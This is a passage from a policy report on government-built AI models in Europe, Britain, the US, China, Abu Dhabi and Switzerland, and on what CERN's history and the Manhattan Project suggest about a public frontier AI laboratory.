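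Domyn already had models with up to 355 billion weights and works with Nvidia, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. In this arrangement, the public side provides the machines, sets a minimum model size and requires an open result, while the consortium does the research.

EUROPA is using JUPITER, a supercomputer in the German town of Jülich that hundreds of research projects share. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, explains why sharing the machine is awkward. The experimental model is a "mixture of experts" with 952 billion weights, most of them in groups called experts. Each fragment of text passes through only eight of the 384 experts in a layer, so processing it uses only about 33 billion weights, which saves a great deal of computing. But the whole model is too big for one chip, so the engineers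 have to spread it over hundreds of chips that must constantly exchange data.

JUPITER's designers built it for science in general, and its network is a bottleneck for this kind of work. Data moves between groups of AI chips 36 times more slowly than between an AI chip and the ordinary processor beside it. At first, each AI chip processed only 90 fragments a second. The engineers then cut much of the traffic, moved some stored data into the ordinary processors' memory, and freed space on the AI chips, which raised the speed to about 1,300 fragments a second.

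If the model needs 15 trillion fragments, as Meta's did, training it on the experiment's 384 chips would take almost 14 years at the original speed and just under a year at the new one. The consortium can shorten that by running several such groups of chips side by side, as far as its share of the machine allows.

The consortium concludes that public infrastructure can sustain "frontier scale", which is true of the number of weights but misleading about the computing. The rule of thumb for estimating training computation counts only the weights in use, so this run would need about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twelfth of what Meta's 2024 model needed. The Commission's threshold of 400 billion weights has the same flaw, because a developer can meet it with a mixture of experts that takes fairly little computing to train. Besides, the consortium was still reporting speed tests in mid-November,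 about five months after it won.

OpenEuroLLM, a separate consortium, works at a smaller scale and publishes more. It started in 2025 with a budget of about €37 million. It has trained a model with 9 billion weights, called Prelude, and has moved on to one with 32 billion. The project promises to release its data, code and test results along with the weights, so that outsiders can check how it made its models. Its engineers use public supercomputers in several countries.

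### Britain pays its universities

Britain has no machine or budget on the scale of EFAI's, and its government decided not to compete on size. In March 2026 it proposed one laboratory for fundamental AI research, with up to £40 million over six years and free computing time on public machines worth tens of millions of pounds (*Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*). In June UKRI, the country's main public research funder, announced two laboratories instead and raised the total to as much as £60 million. If the money is split equally, each laboratory will get at most £30 million, a quarter less than the £40 million proposed for the single one. Over six years, that is about £5 million a year each.

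SOFAIR, short for Science of Fundamental AI Research, is based at University College London and led by David Barber. Its researchers will look for new architectures and try to build open-source models that run on widely available hardware.

BOLD, the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab, is based at Oxford under Jakob Foerster. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* sets out three lines of research. The most radical is a search for alternatives to backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each weight contributed to an error so that training can adjust the weights. Practically every large model depends on backpropagation, which uses a lot of memory and energy. Researchers have looked for a replacement for decades, and a good one would change the economics of the field. BOLD will also develop systems that help scientists form and test hypotheses,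 and robots that learn from limited data. It plans to begin with 12 fellows and 18 PhD students, and to publish its software and model weights.

The two laboratories may not receive all the money. Each was to get about £8 million at first, and the remaining £44 million or so depended on an assessment in autumn 2026. UKRI does not appear to have announced the outcome by early December.

These are academic laboratories. Universities employ the researchers, and the professors proposed the research programmes. Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, chaired the panel that judged the proposals. The British government's role amounts to awarding two unusually large grants. That may be sensible, since the research will probably produce many failures and universities tolerate failed experiments better than a ministry does. But £5 million a year is not enough to test whether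 a promising idea still works in a model the size of EUROPA's.

### The American laboratories find a partner

In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to use AI in its 17 national laboratories, which many proposals use as a model. The programme, called the Genesis Mission, connects the laboratories and is meant to double the productivity of American research and engineering within ten years.

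The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission covers 26 challenges, including fusion energy, predicting water supplies and digitising old nuclear records. The department is also building a shared platform of data, AI models, computers and automated laboratories. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the department had awarded $320 million for the platform by the summer of 2026 and invited bids for another $294 million to work on the challenges. Most of this money came from the department's normal budget. The White House also asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support the Genesis Mission and pay for new supercomputers. The House of Representatives had signalled that it would leave the money out, and the Senate was still deciding.

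IFP supports the programme but thinks it lacks focus. The executive order compares the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but IFP points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while the Genesis Mission has 26. IFP also wants the department to think carefully before it trains new models, since industry leads in scientific AI. IFP thinks a public model could still be worthwhile if it had open weights, drew on the laboratories' unusual data or helped government scientists learn modern methods.

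The department depends on companies throughout this work. At least 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, have signed agreements with it. Members of its consortium contribute computing power, expertise or access to their models, and in return can use government data and facilities. IFP considers this a good arrangement if federal scientists learn from the companies, but a bad one if the government only hands over money and data.

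Genesis-Science-1, a planned open-weight model for scientific research, is the closest the programme comes to a state-built general model. In August the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced that it would develop the model with Arcee, an American start-up that builds models from start to finish. Arcee's largest earlier model is a mixture of experts with 400 billion weights. Laboratories, universities and companies can offer scientific text, code, practice tasks and tests that experts have checked. The department then leads a review to select from these offers.

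The timetable was unusually fast for a government. On its portal, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) gave applicants one week to offer the first batch of data and, if selected, two more weeks to deliver it. New contractor-operated laboratories have recently needed 18 months to open, so speed is a real advantage of hiring a company. The drawback is that much of the skill of training a model stays with Arcee. In August the model was still a plan, so there were no results to judge.

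The U.S. Department of Energy also plans to establish a Scientific Superintelligence Lab through its *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*. The lab would gather data from all 17 national laboratories, train open-source models in fields where the department has unique data, and explore "self-driving" laboratories, in which AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out. In late 2025 the office's web page listed a team of four, led by the technology entrepreneur Ritankar Das, and its contact details still contained the placeholder text "The Office of Placeholder". A team that small could coordinate data but could not train a frontier model. The plan is also more modest than the lab's name implies, because it concerns models for particular sciences.

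### China has an institute for general AI

China has a public institute devoted solely to general AI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with government backing, under Song-Chun Zhu, who had left the University of California, Los Angeles, to lead it. It also runs the State Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence with Peking University. "State key laboratory" is a national status that brings central government support. Reliable figures for BIGAI's budget and computing power are hard to find.

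BIGAI's director, Zhu, has long doubted the method behind today's leading models. He contrasts a parrot, which repeats what it has heard, with a crow, which works out for itself how to get passing cars to crack its nuts. He thinks general AI should be like the crow, able to do many tasks with little data, and should have its own values and understand cause and effect. In January 2024 BIGAI presented Tong Tong, a virtual girl in a simulated home who gives herself small jobs such as wiping up spilt milk. Its researchers compared her abilities to a three- or four-year-old's.

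Tong Tong is a research demonstration and is hard to compare with a chatbot that can write software. If Zhu is right that large language models repeat text without understanding it, BIGAI's work might eventually matter a great deal. For now, China's competitive general-purpose models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, also founded in 2020 with government support, does work closer to ordinary AI development. It publishes the open-weight Intern models and does safety research, including a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. In July 2025 it released Intern-S1, a model for science with 241 billion weights. It joined a language model from Alibaba, which supplied most of the weights, to its own image-reading component, then trained the combination on another 5 trillion tokens, about half of them scientific. The laboratory reported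 that Intern-S1 beat leading closed models at some specialised tasks, such as planning how to synthesise a molecule.

This is a cheap and effective way for a public laboratory to produce something useful, but the laboratory's starting point then depends on what a company has decided to give away.

### Abu Dhabi and Switzerland

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, went further than most by training large models itself. In September 2023 it released Falcon 180B, an open-weight model with 180 billion weights, trained on 3.5 trillion fragments of text. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 chips in Amazon's data centres. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, placed Falcon between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been released six months earlier.

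The institute then turned to smaller models. The largest of its Falcon-H1 models, from May 2025, has 34 billion weights, and the smallest is designed for very modest hardware. Small models have many uses, so this need not count as a failure. But Falcon did not stay near the frontier, and to stay there a laboratory would have had to pay for a much bigger training run within a year or two.

Switzerland aimed for openness from the start. In September 2025, its two federal institutes of technology and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on a public supercomputer, using 15 trillion fragments of text in more than 1,000 languages. They published the training methods and code and documented the data. They also left out websites whose owners had objected to AI companies collecting their text,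 even if the objection came after the text had been collected.

A Swiss hospital or court can find out what went into Apertus, a publicly built model, and run it on its own computers. Companies mostly will not offer both. But training the larger version took only about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of what Meta had used a year earlier.

### How good are the models?

Comparable current scores for state-built models are scarce, so the best available comparison is indirect. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of reasoning, programming, science and other work into a single index. In September 2026 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing reported in *Introducing Quasar 438B* that its new model scored 43, the best European result in the company's comparison, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored highest overall, with 63. In October, Mistral's new Large 4 scored 38, behind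 open models from the Chinese developers Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to Downing (2026), *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

The two European scores may not be fully comparable, because the same article calls Mistral's model the best from outside the United States and China despite its lower score. Either way, Europe's best companies were about 20 points behind the leader, and they have more computing power and commercial experience than the teams behind Apertus and OpenEuroLLM. Those teams' models are also much smaller, and Apertus is more than a year old. Both are very unlikely to score close to Mistral's model on this index.

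General scores are a somewhat unfair test of models that governments built for other reasons. Apertus should be judged partly on its languages and documentation, and Intern-S1 on chemistry. But general scores do matter if a state laboratory is meant to end dependence on American frontier models, and so far they are discouraging. EUROPA will be a better test, because the Commission asked for a model that outperforms the state of the art on a range of relevant tasks.

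### Where the companies come in

The budgets are small by the standards of the industry, and companies supply something essential to nearly every project.

| Project | Public contribution | What companies contribute |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI | Computing time | €800 million over five years |
| EUROPA | Up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's capacity for a year | Domyn leads the project |
| SOFAIR and BOLD | Up to £60 million over six years | Partnerships, which BOLD is still seeking |
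| Genesis-Science-1 | Scientific data, experts and the selection process | Arcee develops the model |
| Intern-S1 | The laboratory and its further training | Alibaba's language model |
| Falcon 180B | The institute and its researchers | Amazon's data centres |
| Apertus | Universities and a public supercomputer | Nvidia's chips |

Most of the Western projects also leave their scientists where they already work. This costs less than building a campus, and it is politically easier because every participating university or region gets a share of the project. But it makes large training runs harder, because the people who can fix a failing run may work for different institutions and may have to wait for time on a shared machine.

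A laboratory with £5 million a year has good reason to work on a new training method, a neglected language or a scientific speciality rather than compete on size. The modest results so far are therefore little evidence of whether a government could reach the frontier if it spent tens of billions, as Leicht and Juijn and colleagues propose. Falcon 180B is the closest to a direct test. It came within a generation of the best company model in 2023, when training a frontier model cost far less than it does now.

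## What does CERN's history show?

Governments have never built a frontier model together, but they have shared an expensive laboratory, CERN, for more than 70 years. That is why so many proposals use its name. However, CERN's founders deliberately chose a field that was easy to share, and general-purpose AI is much harder to share.

### How CERN began

According to *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961), the laboratory came about because physicists wanted bigger machines and politicians wanted joint projects that would make European unity visible. Lew Kowarski was one of the physicists who set up CERN, so he knew the events at first hand but had some reason to describe them favourably.

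The machines were particle accelerators, which smash particles into matter at very high energies so that physicists can study what comes out. An American accelerator was producing discoveries by 1947, and no European country seemed willing to pay for a serious competitor. Several European physicists had learned to work with diplomats while advising a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and they began to discuss a joint laboratory. In December 1949 Raoul Dautry, the head of France's atomic energy agency, told a conference in Lausanne that European states should fund a research institution together.

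CERN's founders chose high-energy physics over nuclear physics, the obvious subject. Governments were willing to spend money on atomic energy, but they were also secretive about it. High-energy physics was close enough to atomic energy to share its prestige, and countries could work on it together because it was further removed from bombs and reactors.

The United States gave the plan a decisive push. In June 1950 Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate and member of the American delegation, persuaded a UNESCO conference in Florence to support regional research laboratories. The State Department had authorised his proposal. Krige (2004), in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN*, argues that the United States had several interests in it:

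- It wanted to bring West Germany back into Western Europe through shared institutions that would also restrain it, as the Marshall Plan and the plan for a joint coal and steel industry were meant to do.
- It expected to benefit from European basic research, especially as many American physicists were returning to weapons work on the hydrogen bomb.
- It could learn informally, from scientists who met there, what physicists in the Soviet Union and elsewhere were able to do.

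Rabi insisted that the laboratory have an accelerator but no nuclear reactor. He thought a reactor would break up the collaboration, because each government would prioritize its own industry, military and private atomic dealings with Washington. A reactor would also have shut out the Germans, because the Allies still barred them from building reactors.

In *Cern's Early History Revisited*, Herwig Schopper (2005), a former director-general of CERN, points out that Rabi mostly summarised what European physicists and politicians had already proposed, and then, in Rabi's own words, "bowed out". The two accounts are fairly compatible. Europeans had the idea and did nearly all the work, but they had reason to fear that Washington would obstruct a European nuclear laboratory, and Rabi's speech removed that fear.

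Pierre Auger, UNESCO's head of natural sciences, then took the unorthodox step of recruiting expert consultants as individuals instead of asking governments to send representatives. As a result, scientists had worked out a plan before diplomats began to negotiate. The consultants proposed two accelerators, an ordinary one that Europe could build quickly and one that would be the largest in the world.

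In February 1952 governments agreed to set up a provisional organisation, which eleven had joined by May. It needed only five members and $100,000 to start. Twelve countries signed the permanent convention between July and December 1953, but it could not take effect until seven of them, covering three-quarters of the budget, had ratified it. The last two ratifications needed, from France and West Germany, arrived on 29 September 1954. By then builders had been digging at the Geneva site for four months, and the organisation had 120 staff.

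The expected cost also grew. Delegates in Florence guessed a little over $3 million, according to a news report reprinted in Today in Science History's *Prof. Rabi of U. S. at Unesco Parley Asks Setting Up*, but by late 1952 the planners expected to spend about $27 million over seven years. CERN finished the large accelerator in November 1959, almost exactly ten years after the Lausanne conference.

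### The convention

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the organisation to pure research and work closely related to it. CERN may have "no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Members must help with the exchange of people and scientific information, but each may hold back anything it thinks would harm its security.

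A council of the member states governs CERN. Each member may send up to two delegates but has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting. The budget needs two-thirds of those voting, a new research programme needs two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new member needs a unanimous vote. The staff may not take instructions from any government.

Each member state's contribution to CERN depends mainly on its national income, averaged over three years. Under the scale for 2026, Germany pays 20.4 per cent of the members' total, Britain 15.1 per cent and France 13.0 per cent. Estonia pays 0.17 per cent, or about 2 million Swiss francs compared with Germany's 252 million, but has the same vote in the Council.

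The large contributors have slightly more protection than this suggests. The cover page of CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) sets out how members were to vote on the report. The Finance Committee, which only makes a recommendation, needed a majority of states that also paid at least 51 per cent of the contributions. Germany, Britain and France together pay 48.5 per cent, just too little to block such a recommendation by themselves. The Council then made the final decision by counting states, regardless of how much each paid.

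CERN had revenues of 1.44 billion Swiss francs in 2025, of which the member states contributed 1.23 billion. At the end of that year, CERN had the equivalent of 2,575 full-time staff on its own budget, about a third of them on fixed-term contracts, and 1,235 fellows and graduates. It also had 12,639 "users", visiting researchers who come to do experiments, or almost five for every member of staff.

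### Why the countries kept sharing

CERN owes much of its success to having more users than staff. The staff build and run the accelerators, while most of the researchers who use them remain employed by universities and institutes at home. A country that pays for CERN therefore doesn't lose its physicists to Geneva. They visit to use a machine that their own government could not afford, then return to teach their students what they have learned.

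CERN's main accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), also gives members a strong reason to stay. It is a ring 27 kilometres long, and a country that built a small fraction of it alone would not get the same fraction of the physics. Thousands of people can study the same recorded collision data without using it up. At the end of 2025, 1,200 doctoral students were working on just one of the LHC's experiments.

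CERN's members have also had little to compete over. No company sells access to a better collider, so physicists who want to work at the highest energies have few other places to go. A new particle has no obvious buyer or urgent military use, so members can publish everything without giving away valuable commercial or military secrets.

CERN's member states compete for its contracts. *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* describes how CERN compares each country's share of supply contracts with its share of the budget. A country that pays 5 per cent of the budget and wins 4 per cent of the contracts has a return of 0.8, and CERN classes it as "poorly balanced". These contracts give finance ministers a reason to support CERN even if they have no interest in particle physics.

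### Is AI as easy to share?

Computing power is much easier to divide than an accelerator, which is useless half-built. A computing cluster half the size can still train a smaller model, and a government can buy chips, rent them or spread them over several cities. The London think tank Chatham House notes that a public AI institute could therefore grow much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects. This flexibility also weakens the reason to share, since each country can have a modest machine of its own, and most of Europe's programmes have taken this approach.

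At the frontier, countries again have a reason to pool their money. A very large training run needs huge numbers of closely connected chips, and few countries would pay alone for the 200,000 superchips that Juijn and colleagues want. But chips age quickly, so an AI laboratory's members would have to agree on a new purchase every few years. CERN, by contrast, is now upgrading the LHC, which first ran in 2008, for another long period of use. The AI laboratory's members would also compete for time on the machine, because two teams cannot use the same chip-hour, but they could share the finished model, much as physicists share collision data.

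A bigger problem with the comparison is that a public AI laboratory would start behind private companies that keep their best methods secret. CERN's founders wanted to catch up with American laboratories that were also public, and a European physicist could join the leaders by helping to build a better accelerator. Chatham House's version of an AI laboratory would study safety and probably not own the most capable models, so it would depend on companies for access and information. Being behind might also make it less attractive to researchers. If it drew safety researchers away from the companies, those researchers would be further from the systems they most need to watch.

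CERN itself now wants a company's help with AI. On 15 October 2026 it signed a declaration of intent with the French developer Mistral to build what CERN describes as the first foundation model for collider physics. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The partners would train this one on billions of simulated proton collisions. Physicists currently use a chain of specialised programs to turn detector signals into a list of particles, and one model could take over several of those steps. It could also search for unexpected signals and help assess designs for new detectors.

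CERN would bring the physics, the data and decades of experience in large-scale computing, while Mistral would bring its skill in training large models. The two have not disclosed a budget or timetable, according to Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026), and the planned model is specialized, at least at first. But even with its computing experience and about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of LHC data, CERN chose to work with a company that does not lead the field. A new public laboratory would probably need similar help.

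The comparison with CERN is weakest on military value. CERN's founders could leave out the reactor and keep the accelerator. Nobody can separate general-purpose AI as neatly, because a model that finds flaws in software for a hospital can find them for an attacker. Rabi's warning about reactors applies almost word for word to a frontier model, which would have both industrial and military uses and would tempt members to protect their private arrangements with Washington. Leicht expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to hesitate over his project for roughly that reason.

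Two of CERN's rules, doing no military work and publishing results openly, would conflict at an AI laboratory. The laboratory could refuse all military contracts, but if it published its weights, any army could use them. Keeping the weights secret would avoid that, but the laboratory would lose the openness that makes CERN easy to trust. The clause that lets members withhold information for security reasons would also matter far more than it does at CERN, since members might withhold the very data and methods that others had joined to get.

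Visiting scientists would be harder to manage too. Visitors to a secret laboratory would all take valuable knowledge home, and some would return to competing companies. An open laboratory with less capable models could easily copy CERN's arrangement. A permanent team would train the models, and visitors would come to study them or use them for science.

The American attitude would probably be different as well. In 1950 the United States could welcome European physics research because the results would be public and had no immediate use. A laboratory meant to end Europe's dependence on American models would compete with some of America's most valuable companies while buying American chips. The US government might still tolerate it, or even welcome a stronger ally, but the European founders could not count on the kind of American support that Rabi gave CERN.

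Chatham House adds that it may be harder to found an international body now than just after the Second World War, because most leading AI developers are in the United States and China. That is true of a worldwide laboratory, which CERN was not. CERN began during the Cold War, and the Eastern European members of UNESCO did not respond to their invitation. Yugoslavia was among the founders, but it was outside the Soviet bloc. CERN is therefore a better precedent for a group of friendly countries than for a joint project of rivals.

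### What the treaty could still offer

The best reply to these objections is that CERN's supporters admire its institutional design more than its accelerators. Hoos and Irgens value its treaty, its stable public funding and a council that hears from both politicians and scientists. The convention allows each country two delegates, but the mix of politicians and scientists is a custom. Chatham House thinks that CERN's treaty status gives it more protection from political pressure than a national laboratory could expect, and that its varied membership makes it harder for special interests to capture.

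Most of these features don't depend on openness. A group of countries could replace the duty to publish with rules for secure access and still keep the equal votes, the income-based contributions and the staff's independence from governments. A small country would then own part of a model that no other member could switch off at will. A government that worries about another Fable 5 directive might value shared ownership more than the right to read the laboratory's papers.

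A treaty provides only limited stability, however. Since 1961 any CERN member has been free to leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, so the funding has lasted because governments still want to belong. Even a founder can refuse a large new expense. In 2024 Germany said it could not afford its expected €4–5 billion share of a new collider, which CERN thought would cost about €16 billion, according to Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe’s nuclear research organisation*. The Council now hopes to be ready for a final decision by 2028, as Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026) reports.

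An AI laboratory would ask for large new sums much more often than CERN does. Juijn and colleagues' plan would cost about seven times as much per year as CERN, and the price of staying at the frontier rises steeply every year. CERN's members are used to a budget that changes slowly. They also get much of their money back in contracts, but an AI laboratory would spend most of its budget on equipment, with chips from American designers and Asian factories. Builders and electricity companies in the host countries would benefit, but the other members might complain.

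Speed is the other difficulty. Kowarski thought CERN succeeded partly because its founders started small while the lawyers were still at work. An AI coalition could easily do the same by renting computing time for a small team before any treaty was ready. He also credited the scientists' involvement in planning from the beginning and their sharply defined goal of building the biggest machine in the world. Such a goal is harder to copy in AI. CERN's designers spent seven years on their accelerator and still finished ahead of the Americans, who were building a similar one, but an AI model that would have been the world's biggest when design work began would be obsolete long before seven years had passed.

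## What do the Manhattan Project and the American national laboratories show?

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, moved much faster than CERN. The US Army took charge of it in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. People who want an AI laboratory to be quick, secret and enormous therefore often cite it, as the US-China commission did. The project also left several permanent laboratories, whose later history is probably a better guide to what a state laboratory would become after its first few years.

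### Mostly factories

Building the bomb was largely an industrial job. The physicists needed either a few kilograms of plutonium or several dozen kilograms of enriched uranium, and in 1942 the United States had almost none of either. Uranium-235, the useful kind, makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium and behaves chemically like the rest, so engineers had to separate it by a tiny difference in weight.

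The government paid for several methods of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, one plant pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Another bent beams of uranium atoms with giant magnets, which make the lighter atoms curve more sharply. At Hanford in Washington State, nuclear reactors turned ordinary uranium into plutonium.

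Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending to the end of 1945:

| Site or purpose | Cost in dollars of the time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford | $390 million | 21% |
| Special operating materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
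| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |
| Total | $1,890 million | 100% |

Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, received only 4 per cent of the project's money, but the factories depended on its work. In 1944 its physicists found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the simplest kind of bomb, in which a gun fires one piece of metal into another. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised the laboratory around a much harder design that used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium. If that design had failed, the $390 million spent on Hanford would have produced plutonium that nobody could use in a bomb.

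Some plans for AI would divide their money similarly. Leicht would spend more than half of his $500 billion on chips and data centres and 13 per cent on staff. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* also stresses infrastructure, citing the power supplies and huge data centres that xAI is building around Memphis.

The Manhattan Project went far over budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, officials first expected to spend about $148 million between 1942 and 1944. They spent about $1.3 billion in those years, and $2.2 billion by the end of 1946. Congress had little chance to object, because the War Department discouraged members who asked questions. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the department effectively unlimited funding, although they knew almost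 nothing about the project.

At its peak, the Manhattan Project consumed about 0.4 per cent of American national output. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, put the modern equivalent at $100 billion a year. That would be a lot of money for a laboratory, but it would rent only six or seven clusters at the price Anthropic was paying xAI in June 2026. An AI laboratory would also have to outbid some of the world's richest companies for its equipment, whereas nobody else was trying to buy a uranium plant in 1944.

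The project also had an enormous workforce, with 125,310 workers in June 1944, less than two years after the Army took over. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about half a million people worked on it during the war, or roughly one American in 250. The total is so much larger because turnover was high. A fifth of Hanford's construction workers left in an average month, many because of illness, another job or the bleak conditions. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most.

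### Inside the fence

Oppenheimer began recruiting for Los Alamos in late 1942. He persuaded whole university research groups to move there, and some brought their equipment, including Harvard's cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. British scientists joined them from the end of 1943. Recruiting was easier because the country was at war and many of the recruits thought they were racing Hitler to build the bomb, which are advantages a peacetime AI laboratory could not count on.

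The Army originally wanted the scientists at Los Alamos to become officers. Isidor Rabi, who later helped create CERN, and the physicist Robert Bacher objected that research would suffer if scientists had to obey military superiors. Oppenheimer accepted their objection, and the University of California managed Los Alamos under contract, making it an early contractor-operated laboratory.

The scientists still had little freedom outside work. According to a history posted by the Federation of American Scientists, they could travel no more than 100 miles from Los Alamos, and only once a month. They could not vote, and Army agents eavesdropped on them in the bars of Santa Fe.

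General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, wanted similar control over what workers knew. Under his system of compartments, each worker learned only what the job required. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) explains that the colour of a badge showed how much its wearer was allowed to know. Construction workers and junior engineers wore red and blue badges. Senior scientists wore white badges, which usually meant the wearer knew the project was building an atomic bomb.

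Oppenheimer insisted that scientists could not solve hard problems if their work was compartmentalized. White-badge holders at Los Alamos therefore met every week to hear about the project's progress and discuss its main difficulties, whatever their specialities. Groves tolerated these meetings at Los Alamos but kept work at the other sites strictly compartmentalized. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) points out that Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many components the project needed. He was right about the project as a whole, since a worker at Oak Ridge could run a control panel well without knowing what it was for.

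Keeping workers ignorant could also be dangerous. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that engineers at Oak Ridge did not know enough about the bomb to realise that storing too much enriched uranium together, especially in water, could start a chain reaction. They changed their plans only after Los Alamos insisted on telling them. An AI laboratory with strict compartments could have the same problem if the people running a model did not know what its testers had found.

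### The spies who got in

The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union. According to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, Soviet intelligence heard in September 1941 that Britain and the United States were discussing a bomb, almost a year before the Army set up its organisation to build one. The secrecy also alerted a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, who noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942.

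The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, who passed on detailed information about the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, another physicist, supplied material that confirmed much of it. David Greenglass, an Army machinist who worked on the explosives, sent what he learned through his wife and brother-in-law. All three were at Los Alamos at the same time, and none knew that the others were spying. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) describes another spy, Oscar Seborer, whom historians identified only in 2019.

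These failures came despite an intense effort to prevent leaks. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that the Army's own history of the project counted more than 1,500 leak investigations. But most of the known spies were hard to spot because they had volunteered for ideological reasons and did not need to be paid. Tighter compartmentalization might have limited what Greenglass could learn, but it would have done less to limit Fuchs, who needed to know the design to do his job.

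The Department of Energy estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The device the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was almost identical to the one Los Alamos had tested four years earlier. Even with the design, the Soviets had to build their own factories and reactors, which took about 600,000 people according to estimates Wellerstein has seen. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would need only enough chips to run it. Aschenbrenner is therefore right to worry about spies, but the Manhattan Project is poor evidence that a government project would keep them out.

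### Why the work continued without a German bomb

Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. But Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942, when the Manhattan Project had barely begun, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). German physicists and the armaments chief, Albert Speer, thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials elsewhere.

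The Bulletin accepts that the American scientists were right to push ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. They could know much more by November 1944, when an American intelligence team in Strasbourg captured papers from German physicists showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

The work continued at full speed. In May 1945, the month Germany surrendered, the project spent $69 million, slightly more than in January.

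Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British group, was one of the few people who thought Germany's giving up on a bomb was a reason to stop. He had already been shocked in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its effort, he asked to go home. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in the journal Science, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

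In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat gives several reasons why others stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some expected the bomb to end the war with Japan and save American lives. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide what happened to their work.

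This is one man's recollection, forty years later, of colleagues he disagreed with. Security rules also made it harder for anyone to follow Rotblat in leaving. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. Rotblat easily refuted it, but the chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so Rotblat had to tell colleagues that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland.

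The project's continuation does not prove that it had unstoppable momentum. The United States was still fighting Japan, and anyone who had never cared much about the German bomb had no reason to change course. Not everyone heard the good news about Germany's bomb effort, either. A group of Chicago scientists wrote in June 1945 that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German achievements until the last day of the European war. Compartmentalization may have kept them from seeing information that weakened their main reason for working on the bomb.

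Still, the project's original justification disappeared without prompting a serious official review of whether to finish it. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the law professor Roberto Tallarita (2026) finds similar arguments among AI developers who keep working on systems they consider extremely dangerous. He concludes that if superintelligence is possible, people will very probably build it. This makes it risky to rely on a state laboratory's original purpose to restrain its work. If a government founded a laboratory because it feared that China was ahead, it would need to decide in advance who would check whether that was still true, and what would happen if it wasn't.

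### Two protests that changed nothing

The Chicago group, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck, worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory, a part of the Manhattan Project based at the University of Chicago. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued against using the bomb on Japan without warning. They thought such an attack would make other countries distrust the United States just when it needed their agreement to control nuclear weapons. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the Allied nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

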